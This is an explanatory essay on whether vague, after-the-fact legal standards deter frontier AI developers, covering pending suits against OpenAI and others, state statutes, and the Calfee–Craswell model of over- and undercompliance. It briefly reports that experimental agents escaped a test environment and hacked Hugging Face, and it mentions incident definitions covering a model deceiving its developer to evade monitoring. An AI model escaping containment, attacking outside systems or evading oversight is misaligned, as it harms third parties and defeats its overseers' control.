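# Vague legal standards enforced after the fact: do they deter frontier AI developers?

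## What is a vague standard enforced after the fact, and which ones bind AI developers?

A vague standard is a legal command, such as "take reasonable care", whose content a court or agency fills in when it judges a case. Enforcement after the fact begins once someone has acted, and usually once someone has been harmed. Much of American accident law combines the two, so a surgeon or manufacturer may not learn exactly what the law required until the verdict. The same law applies to frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Economists and legal scholars have long studied how people behave when they cannot know in advance what a court will demand. Some of their models predict too much care and some too little, depending on what is uncertain and how much of the harm the defendant expects to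 pay for.

A pending case shows the problem. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that spring. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide and cut him off from his family, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained in Carrier Management (2025) that the company was faulting Adam for breaking its terms of use by talking to the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act".

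No California statute then in force specified whether a hundred referrals were enough, or whether the software should have ended the conversations or alerted a parent. If the case reaches a verdict, a jury will decide what a reasonable developer would have done, well over a year after OpenAI had to make that decision.

### Rules, standards and the moment of enforcement

A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before people act, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour. A driver can check whether they are complying by looking at the speedometer. "Drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions" is a vague standard, and the driver has to guess whether a judge would later find 50 miles an hour reasonable on that road in fog.

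Ex post enforcement begins after the conduct, and usually after the harm, through lawsuits or penalties, as in the Raines' suit. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that a firm must meet before or while it acts, such as the yearly safety audits that Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2028. A legislature can combine either approach with a precise rule or a vague standard. A speeding ticket enforces a precise rule after the fact, while a licensing board that approves only "adequately safe" products applies a vague standard in advance. A vague standard enforced after the fact gives a developer the least guidance when it chooses its precautions.

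Two kinds of liability recur throughout the debate. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a developer that releases a model without testing for a danger its own staff had flagged is probably negligent. Strict liability applies to harm the defendant caused however much care it took, so the same developer would have to pay even if it had run every available test.

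A claim labeled strict liability can still depend on a vague standard. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* pleads both strict product liability and negligence, with a design-defect count and a failure-to-warn count under each. California courts treat a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A jury applying either test decides after the fact what a vague standard requires, as it does in negligence. Some scholars propose a purer strict liability for advanced AI, with no weighing of risks and benefits.

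A court may also award punitive damages on either kind of claim. These are added to compensation when the conduct was outrageous or knowingly dangerous, such as releasing a chatbot after internal tests had shown it encouraging self-harm.

### What a negligence plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove four elements. The defendant must have owed a duty of care to people in the plaintiff's position. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than the law required. The breach must have caused the harm, and closely enough that a court will hold the defendant responsible for it. Finally, the harm must be of a kind that the law compensates. Death qualifies, but courts are much warier of purely financial or emotional loss.

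A defendant can win by defeating only one element of a claim. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. If a jury agrees, OpenAI would win without anyone deciding whether its safeguards were reasonable, and other developers would not learn from the case what counts as reasonable.

Most of the vagueness lies in breach. The standard of care is the level of precaution that a court decides was legally required. Economists compare it with optimal care, the level at which one more dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability). Suppose a developer can buy safety testing in blocks of $1 million. The first block cuts expected harm by $5 million, the second by $2 million, the third by $1 million and the fourth by $400,000. Optimal care is $3 million of testing. A developer that buys the fourth block because it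 fears a hostile jury is overcompliant, meaning that the law's incentives have led it to take more care than is worthwhile. A developer that stops after the first block because it doubts that anyone will sue is undercompliant, and the public bears $3 million of expected harm that spending another $2 million on testing would have prevented.

Judge Learned Hand wrote this comparison into American law in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. This is hard to calculate for a frontier model, because there is no agreed figure for P, and L ranges from an error in one person's tax return to a catastrophe.

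### Four things the developer does not know

"Legal uncertainty" covers several different kinds of ignorance, and they need separate names because they do not all push a firm the same way.

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is about how much care the law requires. A developer does not know whether a court will expect two weeks or six months of testing before release, or whether it will expect tests for a particular danger at all.

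A developer also can't be sure how accurately a court will measure the care it took. It might do everything a perfectly informed judge would require and still lose, because its records are patchy, an expert misreads them, or jurors who know that harm occurred think the danger was more obvious than it was. Similar errors can let a careless developer escape liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of breach. The plaintiff could then rely on the model's behaviour instead of testing records, which outsiders can rarely interpret.

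It is also uncertain whether anyone will trace the harm to the developer and sue. How likely this is depends heavily on the type of harm. In a case like *Raine*, the chat history identifies the product and preserves the full conversation. The victim of a cyberattack, however, may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which developer made it.

Finally, the size of the award is uncertain. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, is asking for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, among other remedies. For a product with very many users, the total depends almost entirely on what a judge counts as one violation. At the extreme, Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole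 insurance industry could underwrite.

An unclear standard of care may frighten a developer into doing an extra round of testing, but a small chance of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to.

### Why reasonable care is especially hard to define for frontier models

Every negligence case involves some guesswork, but in most fields it shrinks as verdicts accumulate, and frontier AI has very few verdicts. Ramakrishnan describes the cases now before American courts as the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the broadly trained models on which chatbots and AI agents run. The best-known early decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida federal case about another teenager's death, involving the companion-chatbot company Character.AI. In 2025 the judge let most of the family's claims go forward and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the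 chatbot's output, as Bloomberg Government noted. But the judge was ruling on motions to dismiss, and so decided only whether the claims could succeed if the facts alleged were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what care the company owed.

Industry custom normally helps to fill such gaps, because courts treat what careful firms usually do as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what is reasonable. But among AI developers, custom changes from one model release to the next. A jury hearing *Raine* in 2027 would be judging precautions that OpenAI took before the spring of 2025, and it would have to disregard everything the industry had learned since. A developer also could not learn much from the verdict about the model it was about to release, which might be an agent that acts on the user's behalf and carries quite different dangers.

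Independent experts are also scarce. A plaintiff suing a hospital can hire a doctor from another hospital, but the people who know which tests would have caught a flaw in a frontier model work mostly for a handful of companies, nearly all of them potential defendants. Ramakrishnan stresses that society relies heavily on these same companies to discover and understand the risks. If industry custom sets the legal standard, these companies have considerable influence over their own obligations.

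Two disputes about duty add to the difficulty, and the first concerns misuse. Florida accuses OpenAI of supplying information to school shooters. Courts traditionally hesitate to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime, but they sometimes do so when the crime was foreseeable, and nobody yet knows how they will treat general-purpose models. The same answer about chemistry may help a thousand students and one poisoner. Ramakrishnan counts this in favour of negligence over strict liability, because a court asking what was reasonable can weigh benefits that go to the public rather than the developer. That flexibility also makes the standard vaguer.

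The other dispute is over models that a company uses only internally. Product liability developed around goods that reach customers, and Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities it covers poorly. Negligence can in principle cover internal use, but courts have hardly begun to decide what a developer owes to strangers whom a model might harm during testing. The issue stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

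### The lawsuits pending in December 2026

Suits over chatbot conversations are the largest group. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California courts with its co-counsel before it added four more on 14 October 2026. California has coordinated many of them in one proceeding, No. 5431. One of the new complaints concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, his family and the others were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026).

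State governments have sued as well. Florida's suit alleges negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, misrepresentation and violations of a consumer-protection statute. On the same October day as the new family suits, eight more states filed separate but coordinated complaints: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, and Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. The courts may well disagree, and a developer that releases one model nationwide would then have to guess what each state requires.

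Some plaintiffs rely on an even looser standard than reasonable care. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, and the California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators made it broad on purpose. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), seeks no damages. It seeks a court order stopping the companies from developing more advanced models, on the theory that doing so creates a public nuisance. It relies heavily on statements by the companies' own executives that the technology could kill everyone.

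Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own suit over the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported his allegation that OpenAI knowingly built advanced models without adequate monitoring. The caption of the complaint, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision but not the state's new frontier AI statute.

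Both suits seek more than payment for past harm. An injunction can dictate what a developer does next, so a judge who granted one would in effect be writing ex ante regulation for one company, or for five. No judge has done so yet. In September Florida asked its court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The timing suggests that the threat of a court order may have influenced the pause, but the evidence is weak because the summer's incidents had also given OpenAI reasons to pause.

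### Three state statutes

Alongside these general laws, three states have passed statutes specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the statutes share a template, with closely matching definitions, thresholds and duties.

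SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to matters including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its measures to reduce catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The statute lets the company set the thresholds itself.

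Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These deadlines are clear, but the definition of an incident is less so. Mayer Brown (2025) lists loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury and, subject to further conditions, a model's deception of its own developer to get around monitoring. An agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company without injuring anyone does not fit the first description and may or may not fit the second.

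SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The exception to this ban reintroduces a vague standard by allowing a statement "made in good faith" that "was reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

New York has already opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From January, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Illinois sets the same 72-hour deadline, shortened to 24 hours when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, and also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries cover internal models, where tort law has least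 to offer. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The audits will be required every year from 2028.

| Duty | Fixed in advance | Left to later judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (every state) | Almost nothing | What care was reasonable |
| Unfair competition (California) | Almost nothing, unless the practice breaks another law | What is "unfair" |
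| Safety framework (all three statutes) | The duty to publish one | Whether the developer kept to its own general promises |
| Incident reports (all three statutes) | Deadlines of 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Whether an event qualifies |
| Truthful statements on catastrophic risk (California) | The ban itself | "Materially", "good faith", "reasonable" |
| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Yearly, by a third party | How demanding auditors will be |

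The penalties are modest. California can collect up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework, according to Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). Illinois can collect up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only its attorney general may sue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just over the $500 million revenue line, a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas a jury's award has no such cap.

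So the clearest duties cover paperwork and deadlines, and the statutes set no level of safety that a model must reach. How safe a model must be remains a question of negligence law, although the frameworks may give juries some evidence. A plaintiff who cannot prove what a reasonable developer would have done can still show what the defendant promised to do. Bonta is already making a similar argument, alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Developers' lawyers can anticipate this argument, which gives them an obvious reason to keep the published promises few and general.

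## Does uncertainty make a firm take too much care or too little?

Uncertainty can make a firm take too much care or too little. In the mid-1980s, the legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee worked out what determines which happens. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1984) covers the legal applications. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics, which was published in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Most later work on the subject starts from their model.

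### When the firm knows the standard

Suppose a firm knows exactly how much care courts require, and that this is the optimal amount, which costs $100 million and leaves $100 million of expected harm. If the firm spends $100 million, it owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. If it spends $99 million, it saves $1 million but is negligent, so it owes damages for all the harm its product causes, which is now about $101 million in expectation. It has no reason to spend $101 million, because spending $100 million already protects it from liability. The firm therefore spends exactly the optimal amount on care.

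This result depends on liability dropping suddenly once a firm meets the legal standard. A firm that does not know where the standard is has to weigh probabilities instead.

### The condition for too much or too little

Calfee and Craswell's model measures how risky conduct is, for example by the chance that a railway's sparks will set fire to neighbouring fields. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) restates the model in terms of care, which is easier to follow here.

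A firm spends x on care, and the expected harm is then l(x), which falls as x rises. The firm does not know the standard of care when it chooses x. G(x) is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be x or lower, in which case the firm has complied and owes nothing. The chance of liability is therefore 1 − G(x). The density g(x) measures how fast G rises, or how much one more dollar of care improves the firm's chance of having complied. The firm chooses x to minimise its private cost, which is its spending on care plus the damages it expects to pay:

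C(x) = x + (1 − G(x)) · l(x)

Spending one more dollar changes this cost by

C′(x) = 1 + (1 − G(x)) · l′(x) − g(x) · l(x)

At optimal care, one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so l′(x) = −1. Substituting that gives

C′(x) = G(x) − g(x) · l(x)

If g·l is greater than G, the expression is negative, and a firm at optimal care can lower its costs by spending more. It overcomplies. If g·l is less than G, the firm saves money by spending less and undercomplies. It takes optimal care only if the two happen to be equal. (Strictly, the condition gives only the direction in which a firm at optimal care would want to move. It also settles whether the firm ends up above or below that point when the cost curve has a single minimum, as it does in the example below.)

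G in the condition represents the firm's incentive to take less care. Another dollar of care prevents a dollar of harm, but the firm would have paid for that harm only if a court had found it liable. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), an encyclopedia entry on this literature, gives the example of a driver who could prevent $6 of expected harm by slowing down, at a cost to herself of $4. She should slow down, but if she has only a 50% chance of being held liable, doing so saves her just $3 in expected damages, so she keeps her speed.

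The g·l term is the incentive to take more care. Another dollar spent on care slightly improves the firm's chance of satisfying the court, and a firm that satisfies the court pays nothing, even for harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan describes how this might work inside an AI company. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell executives that matching or exceeding best practice in testing and safeguards offers some protection against ruinous damages. That argument is strongest when a little more care greatly improves the firm's chance in court and the remaining harm is large.

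Economists who studied crime had concentrated on the first incentive. In the models that followed Gary Becker's 1968 work, the chance of punishment depended on how much the state spent on enforcement and not on the offender's own conduct, so uncertainty could only weaken deterrence. Calfee and Craswell added that a negligence defendant can usually lower its chance of being held liable by behaving better. According to Schwartz, Goetz independently arrived at the same analysis.

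### A worked example

Suppose that spending x million dollars on safety leaves expected harm of l(x) = 10,000/x, also in millions. Spending $50 million leaves $200 million of expected harm, and spending $200 million leaves $50 million. Each extra million prevents 10,000/x² million of harm, which equals one million when x is 100. Optimal care is therefore $100 million, which leaves $100 million of expected harm. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci use the same curve in their charts, with every figure divided by 100.

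Suppose the firm believes that the court's standard follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the optimal $100 million, so the court is as likely to require too much care as too little. The standard deviation measures the firm's uncertainty, and there is about a two-thirds chance that the court's standard will fall within one standard deviation of $100 million.

| Standard deviation ($ million) | Expected damages saved by $1 more care, at $100 million | Care the firm chooses ($ million) | Chance of liability at that level, if harm occurs |
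|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $8.48 | 110 | 2% |
| 20 | $2.49 | 122 | 14% |
| 40 | $1.50 | 118 | 33% |
| 80 | $1.00 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | $0.70 | 84 | 53% |

When the standard deviation is $5 million, the firm spends more on care to give itself a margin of safety. An extra $10 million cuts its chance of liability from 50% to about 2%, and its expected damages from $50 million to $2 million. Spending beyond that could reduce expected damages by at most another $2 million.

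With a standard deviation of $20 million, the same $10 million margin would leave a 31% chance of liability, so the firm spends $22 million above the optimum. It stops there because another $10 million would save only about $7 million in expected damages. Care peaks at about $122 million when the standard deviation is around $25 million.

Beyond that, the firm would have to spend too much on care to be safe from liability. At a standard deviation of $40 million, each extra dollar improves its odds only half as much as at $20 million, and the firm accepts a one-in-three chance of losing. At $80 million, the two incentives almost exactly cancel, and the firm takes nearly optimal care by coincidence.

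When the uncertainty is $200 million, the incentive to take less care is stronger. If a firm at optimal care spends another dollar, it saves 50 cents because there is less harm to pay for and 20 cents because it is less likely to be found liable. That doesn't cover the dollar, so the firm cuts its spending on care to $84 million. If uncertainty grew without limit, the firm would have an even chance of being found liable whatever it spent, and its spending on care would fall to about $71 million.

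A bell curve this wide extends below zero. A court cannot require a negative amount of safety spending, so the part below zero is most naturally read as the chance that the court finds no duty at all. It might hold, for example, that a developer owes nothing to the victim of a stranger's misuse. That part contains 31% of the distribution when the standard deviation is $200 million and 11% when it is $80 million. In those cases the developer would escape liability regardless of how much it spent on safety.

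Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, sometimes by ruling that there was no duty. He worries that judicial error and litigation costs will otherwise discourage developers from releasing widely useful capabilities. If these dismissals were predictable, developers would know which claims they need not fear. As long as nobody knows which claims judges will dismiss, the prospect of dismissal gives developers less reason to take care across all of them.

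The waste in this example is small. Care and harm together cost $200 million at the optimum and at most $204 million elsewhere in the table, because near the optimum an extra dollar of care prevents about a dollar of harm. The change in who bears the cost is larger. When the firm cuts its spending on care from $100 million to $84 million, it saves $16 million, while expected harm rises by almost $20 million. Too much care can also cost more than the table suggests if the firm takes care by withholding features, because x includes what the developer gives up but not what its users lose.

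Schwartz concludes that firms will generally overcomply unless courts' views vary greatly, and Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci prove a similar result for a firm with average costs. Frontier developers may well be an exception, because a developer that cannot tell whether a court will expect months of testing or none at all is closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The range of what courts might expect is probably narrower for familiar dangers, such as a chatbot discussing suicide with a teenager, where developers already know the main safeguards and plaintiffs are suing.

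### Errors that are right on average

The court in the example has no bias, yet the firm almost never takes optimal care. This contradicted earlier writing, including Richard Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, which suggested that legal errors affect behaviour only when they are biased in one direction. High and low errors do not cancel because the firm's response depends on how tightly they cluster. As a rule of thumb, for a bell curve centred on optimal care, a firm takes too much care if the standard deviation is less than about 80% of the expected harm that remains at optimal care.

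A court that announces the economically correct standard may therefore get the wrong amount of care. Calfee and Craswell considered whether courts could compensate by setting the standard too high or too low. This usually helps, because care moves in the same direction as the announced standard, though by less. In the example, a court that wanted $100 million of care would have to announce a standard of about $75 million if the standard deviation were $20 million, and about $415 million if it were $200 million.

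No judge could calculate such figures for a frontier model. Calfee and Craswell were cautious too, because little was known about how a change in jury instructions alters the spread of verdicts. They also found that if the distribution falls away steeply, a slightly stricter standard can make a firm that already undercomplies take even less care, because an affordable amount of extra spending no longer improves its odds of avoiding liability much.

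### What the court makes the firm pay for

The analysis so far assumes that a negligent firm pays for all the harm that occurs. Calfee and Craswell also analysed a rule under which it pays only for the harm above what a compliant firm would have caused. A firm that just misses the standard then owes almost nothing, so it has no reason to add a margin of safety. The g·l term disappears from the condition, leaving only G. Because G is positive whenever there is any chance of escaping liability, the firm can only undercomply.

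Under the new measure of damages, the firm in the example would spend $94 million on care when the standard deviation is $5 million, $87 million when it is $20 million, and $74 million when it is $200 million. At a standard deviation of $20 million, the firm would therefore spend $13 million too little, whereas under the earlier measure it would have spent $22 million too much.

Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan later argued that this second rule is the real law of negligence, because a plaintiff must prove that the defendant's lack of care caused the injury. Schwartz retells Kahan's illustration of a cricket ground whose owner must decide how high to build a fence. Ten feet is optimal, but every court mistakenly requires eleven. An owner who builds to ten feet is negligent, but he pays only for balls that fly between ten and eleven feet, because an eleven-foot fence would not have stopped the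 higher ones. Because ten feet is optimal, the extra foot would cost more than the harm from those balls, so he builds to ten feet and pays for that harm.

Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle but doubts that courts apply it consistently. It's easy to tell whether a ball would have cleared a higher fence, but much harder to know whether a speeding driver would have hit a pedestrian even at a lawful speed. In cases like the driver's, courts often ignore the question and award the full loss.

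AI cases will probably include both kinds. In a case like *Raine*, experts may be able to work out from the chat history when a reasonable safeguard would have ended the conversation. If the safeguard would not have triggered before the death, a court that applies the causation requirement strictly should award nothing. But nobody can find out whether two more months of testing would have uncovered a model's hidden tendency to attack other companies' servers. If courts award the full loss in such cases, developers have a reason to add a margin of safety to their testing, but if courts dismiss the claims for lack of proof, developers have a reason to skimp on it. The effect of a vague standard of care therefore depends heavily on how courts handle causation, which is a separate element of the claim.

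### Why larger penalties can overshoot

An old remedy for weak enforcement is to raise the penalty. If offenders pay only half the time, doubling the penalty makes them bear the full cost on average. Calfee and Craswell trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, and economists often use it to justify punitive damages.

They showed that the formula works if damages cover only the harm above what compliance would have caused. If damages cover the full loss, multiplying them by one over the chance of liability is always too much, because the larger bill also strengthens the incentive to buy a margin of safety. The correct multiplier at optimal care is

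M = 1 / (1 − G + g·l)

The g·l term makes M's denominator larger, so M is always smaller than the traditional 1/(1 − G). M is below one whenever the firm would overcomply at ordinary damages.

The firm with a standard deviation of $200 million spends $84 million on care. Because it would have a 50% chance of liability at optimal care, the traditional formula doubles its damages, and it then spends $118 million. A multiplier of 1.43 would have led it to spend the optimal $100 million. At a standard deviation of $20 million, the firm was already spending $22 million too much, yet the traditional formula still doubles damages. The correct multiplier would be 0.4. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) again found that dividing the harm by the probability of punishment generally gives the wrong penalty under two of the systems he compared. Under one, the right penalty is never higher than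 the result of that formula, while under the other it can be higher or lower.

Calfee and Craswell found ways to remove the distortion completely. A court could divide each defendant's damages by its chance of losing, so that a firm with a 25% chance would pay four times the harm if it lost, and one with an 80% chance would pay 1.25 times. Every firm would then expect to pay exactly the harm it caused, as under strict liability. But the court would have to estimate that chance in every case, and the most careless defendants would get the smallest multipliers because they were the most likely to lose. Another method would pay firms that took more care than the standard required. It would not require these estimates, but it would bring every firm to court, including those that had harmed nobody.

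The new state AI statutes also cap penalties at a fixed maximum. A firm facing a fixed penalty gains nothing by making the harm smaller, so it takes care only to improve its odds of avoiding the penalty. In the example with a standard deviation of $20 million, spending another $1 million on care lowers the chance of a violation by about two percentage points. If the penalty is California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, that spending lowers the expected fine by about $20,000. A developer would have to fear many violations at once, or a consequence other than the fine, for such a law to affect its safety spending.

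The firm in Calfee and Craswell's model is also risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. An appendix to their paper drops this assumption. A risk-averse firm will pay more than the expected saving to avoid a large loss, so when damages cover the full harm, it takes more care than a risk-neutral firm at every level of uncertainty. Shareholders who own many companies need not worry much about one verdict. Executives whose fortunes and reputations depend on a single AI company have more reason to pay for extra safety, if they expect to still be at the company when the verdict comes.

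### A tiny chance of a vast loss

Calfee and Craswell found that undercompliance is most likely when optimal care leaves very little expected harm. Avoiding liability is then worth little, so a firm has no reason to spend much on improving its chances of avoiding it. They associated this with precautions that reduce the chance of an accident almost to zero. Precautions against AI catastrophe seem to fit that description, since they aim to make a terrible event extremely unlikely.

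A small probability of an enormous loss can still amount to a large expected harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage. A $50 million safety programme would reduce its probability to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme would reduce it to 0.1%. The larger programme costs $150 million more and prevents $800 million more of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. Even with the larger programme, $200 million of expected harm remains (0.1% of $200 billion).

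If $200 million is roughly the optimal amount of care, the rule of thumb implies that a developer able to pay the damages would take too much care as long as the standard deviation of the court's standard was less than about $160 million. If optimal care instead left a one-in-a-million chance of the same catastrophe, the remaining expected harm would be only $200,000. The developer would then take too little care unless it could predict the standard to within about $160,000, which is unrealistically precise. So the effect of uncertainty on care against an unlikely catastrophe depends partly on whether the loss is large enough to offset its low probability.

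The answer also depends on whether courts can distinguish one small risk from another. Suppose a court is equally likely to tolerate any probability of catastrophe between zero and 2%. A developer that has reduced the risk to 0.1% has only a 5% chance of being found negligent if the catastrophe happens. Spending another dollar to prevent another dollar of expected harm saves it about 10 cents, half from the lower harm and half from the better odds. The developer will therefore take far too little care, even though $200 million of expected harm remains. Such a court is too lenient on average, but not necessarily because it is hostile to safety. It might find a 0.1% risk and a 1% risk equally acceptable because both sound small. Ramakrishnan attaches a similar condition to his example, saying that the incentive to choose the better programmes depends on how closely the developer expects the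 court's idea of reasonable care to track the reductions in risk.

There is currently little reason to expect courts to track these probabilities closely. No court has tried a case about an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about them by far more than the difference between 0.1% and 1%. The case for expecting undercompliance on catastrophic risks is therefore stronger than the size of the possible loss suggests, even before considering whether anyone could pay for that loss.

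### Where frontier developers depart from the model

The model has one firm, or many identical ones. Real developers differ, and Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci argue that this makes some uncertainty useful. The usual legal standard is the care that would be reasonable for an average firm. If everyone knew that standard exactly, firms with low safety costs would do the minimum required, and most of those with high costs would still comply, at too high a cost. In their example, every firm with safety costs up to four times the average takes the same care.

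Uncertainty about the legal standard leads firms with different costs of care to take different amounts of it. In the worked example, care is measured by what it would cost an average firm, and the standard deviation is $100 million. With a known standard, a firm that buys care at half the usual price and one that pays double would both take $100 million worth. Under uncertainty, the first takes about $132 million worth, close to its ideal of $141 million, and the second takes $66 million worth, close to its ideal of $71 million. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find that a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents, a moderate amount lowers it almost to the theoretical minimum, and a great deal raises it again. This is an argument for leaving some room for judgement when a company with thousands of engineers and a much smaller rival face the same law, but it does not apply when uncertainty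 is so great that both expect to escape liability.

In the model, care is also a single quantity, and the court judges the same care that prevents harm. A developer divides its spending among many activities, such as testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring users, securing its AI systems against theft and documenting this work. Some of these do more to impress a jury than to protect the public. A developer that wants a margin of safety might therefore produce more paperwork and obtain more outside certificates, while leaving the precautions that a jury would never hear about too weak.

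Some choices are all-or-nothing. A developer either publishes an AI model's weights or keeps them private, and it can't take them back after publishing. Schwartz describes a separate set of models in which people choose only whether to comply. In those models a firm can't add a margin of safety, and mistakes of both kinds reduce compliance, because obeying the law brings less benefit if a careful firm may lose anyway and a careless one may win. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to cause undercompliance in one-off decisions about release than in decisions about how much to spend on testing.

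The model also ignores how much of the activity a firm undertakes. Calfee and Craswell's railway could reduce fires by fitting spark arresters or by running fewer trains, but they set the second choice aside. They noted that when the law controls the arresters but not the number of trains, requiring more than the usual optimum can be worthwhile, because it makes each train more expensive and so discourages some of them. Some overcompliance by AI developers might be worthwhile for a similar reason if courts judged only how carefully a company tested each model, and never whether it should have built the model. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge both, and that they can treat the decision to release a model with a substantial unexplained risk as a failure of care in itself.

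Calfee and Craswell also show that an injurer has less reason to take care if careless victims lose the right to damages, because it may then escape liability for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Courts in most states now divide damages according to fault instead, and the same condition for over- and undercompliance applies if G stands for the share of the loss that the defendant avoids. If juries accept that a user who broke a chatbot's terms of use is partly to blame, developers will pay less in damages for a reason unrelated to their safeguards. Litigation costs, however, can encourage more care. Schwartz points out that victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the suit will cost them, so a firm can sometimes make suing unprofitable by taking extra care.

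The firm in the model can also calculate how much harm would remain at each level of care and how likely each level is to satisfy a court. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines insurance for frontier AI, points out that even insurers will remain very uncertain for some time about the probability of a rare risk from a novel technology. A developer that underestimates the probability of harm by a factor of ten will underestimate both of its reasons for taking care, reducing harm and satisfying a court, by the same factor. It might then take too little care even if it had predicted the legal standard perfectly.

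The firm also cannot easily learn G. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that the analysis had produced neither useful predictions nor specific proposals for reform, because nobody had good evidence of how often courts erred or how injurers responded. Researchers have since tested some of the predictions in laboratories, but they cannot test how a San Francisco jury will judge a model that does not yet exist.

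Finally, Calfee and Craswell assume that a firm will pay whatever the court awards. The developer in Ramakrishnan's illustration has assets of $5 billion, or 2.5% of the damage from the catastrophe. Limited assets do not always reduce care, because money spent on precautions might otherwise have gone to creditors and victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Randolph Beard's 1990 finding that this can act as a subsidy for care. But when a company can pay only a small part of the harm, the liability it would avoid by complying is much smaller than the l(x) in the model, so it gains much less from a margin of safety.

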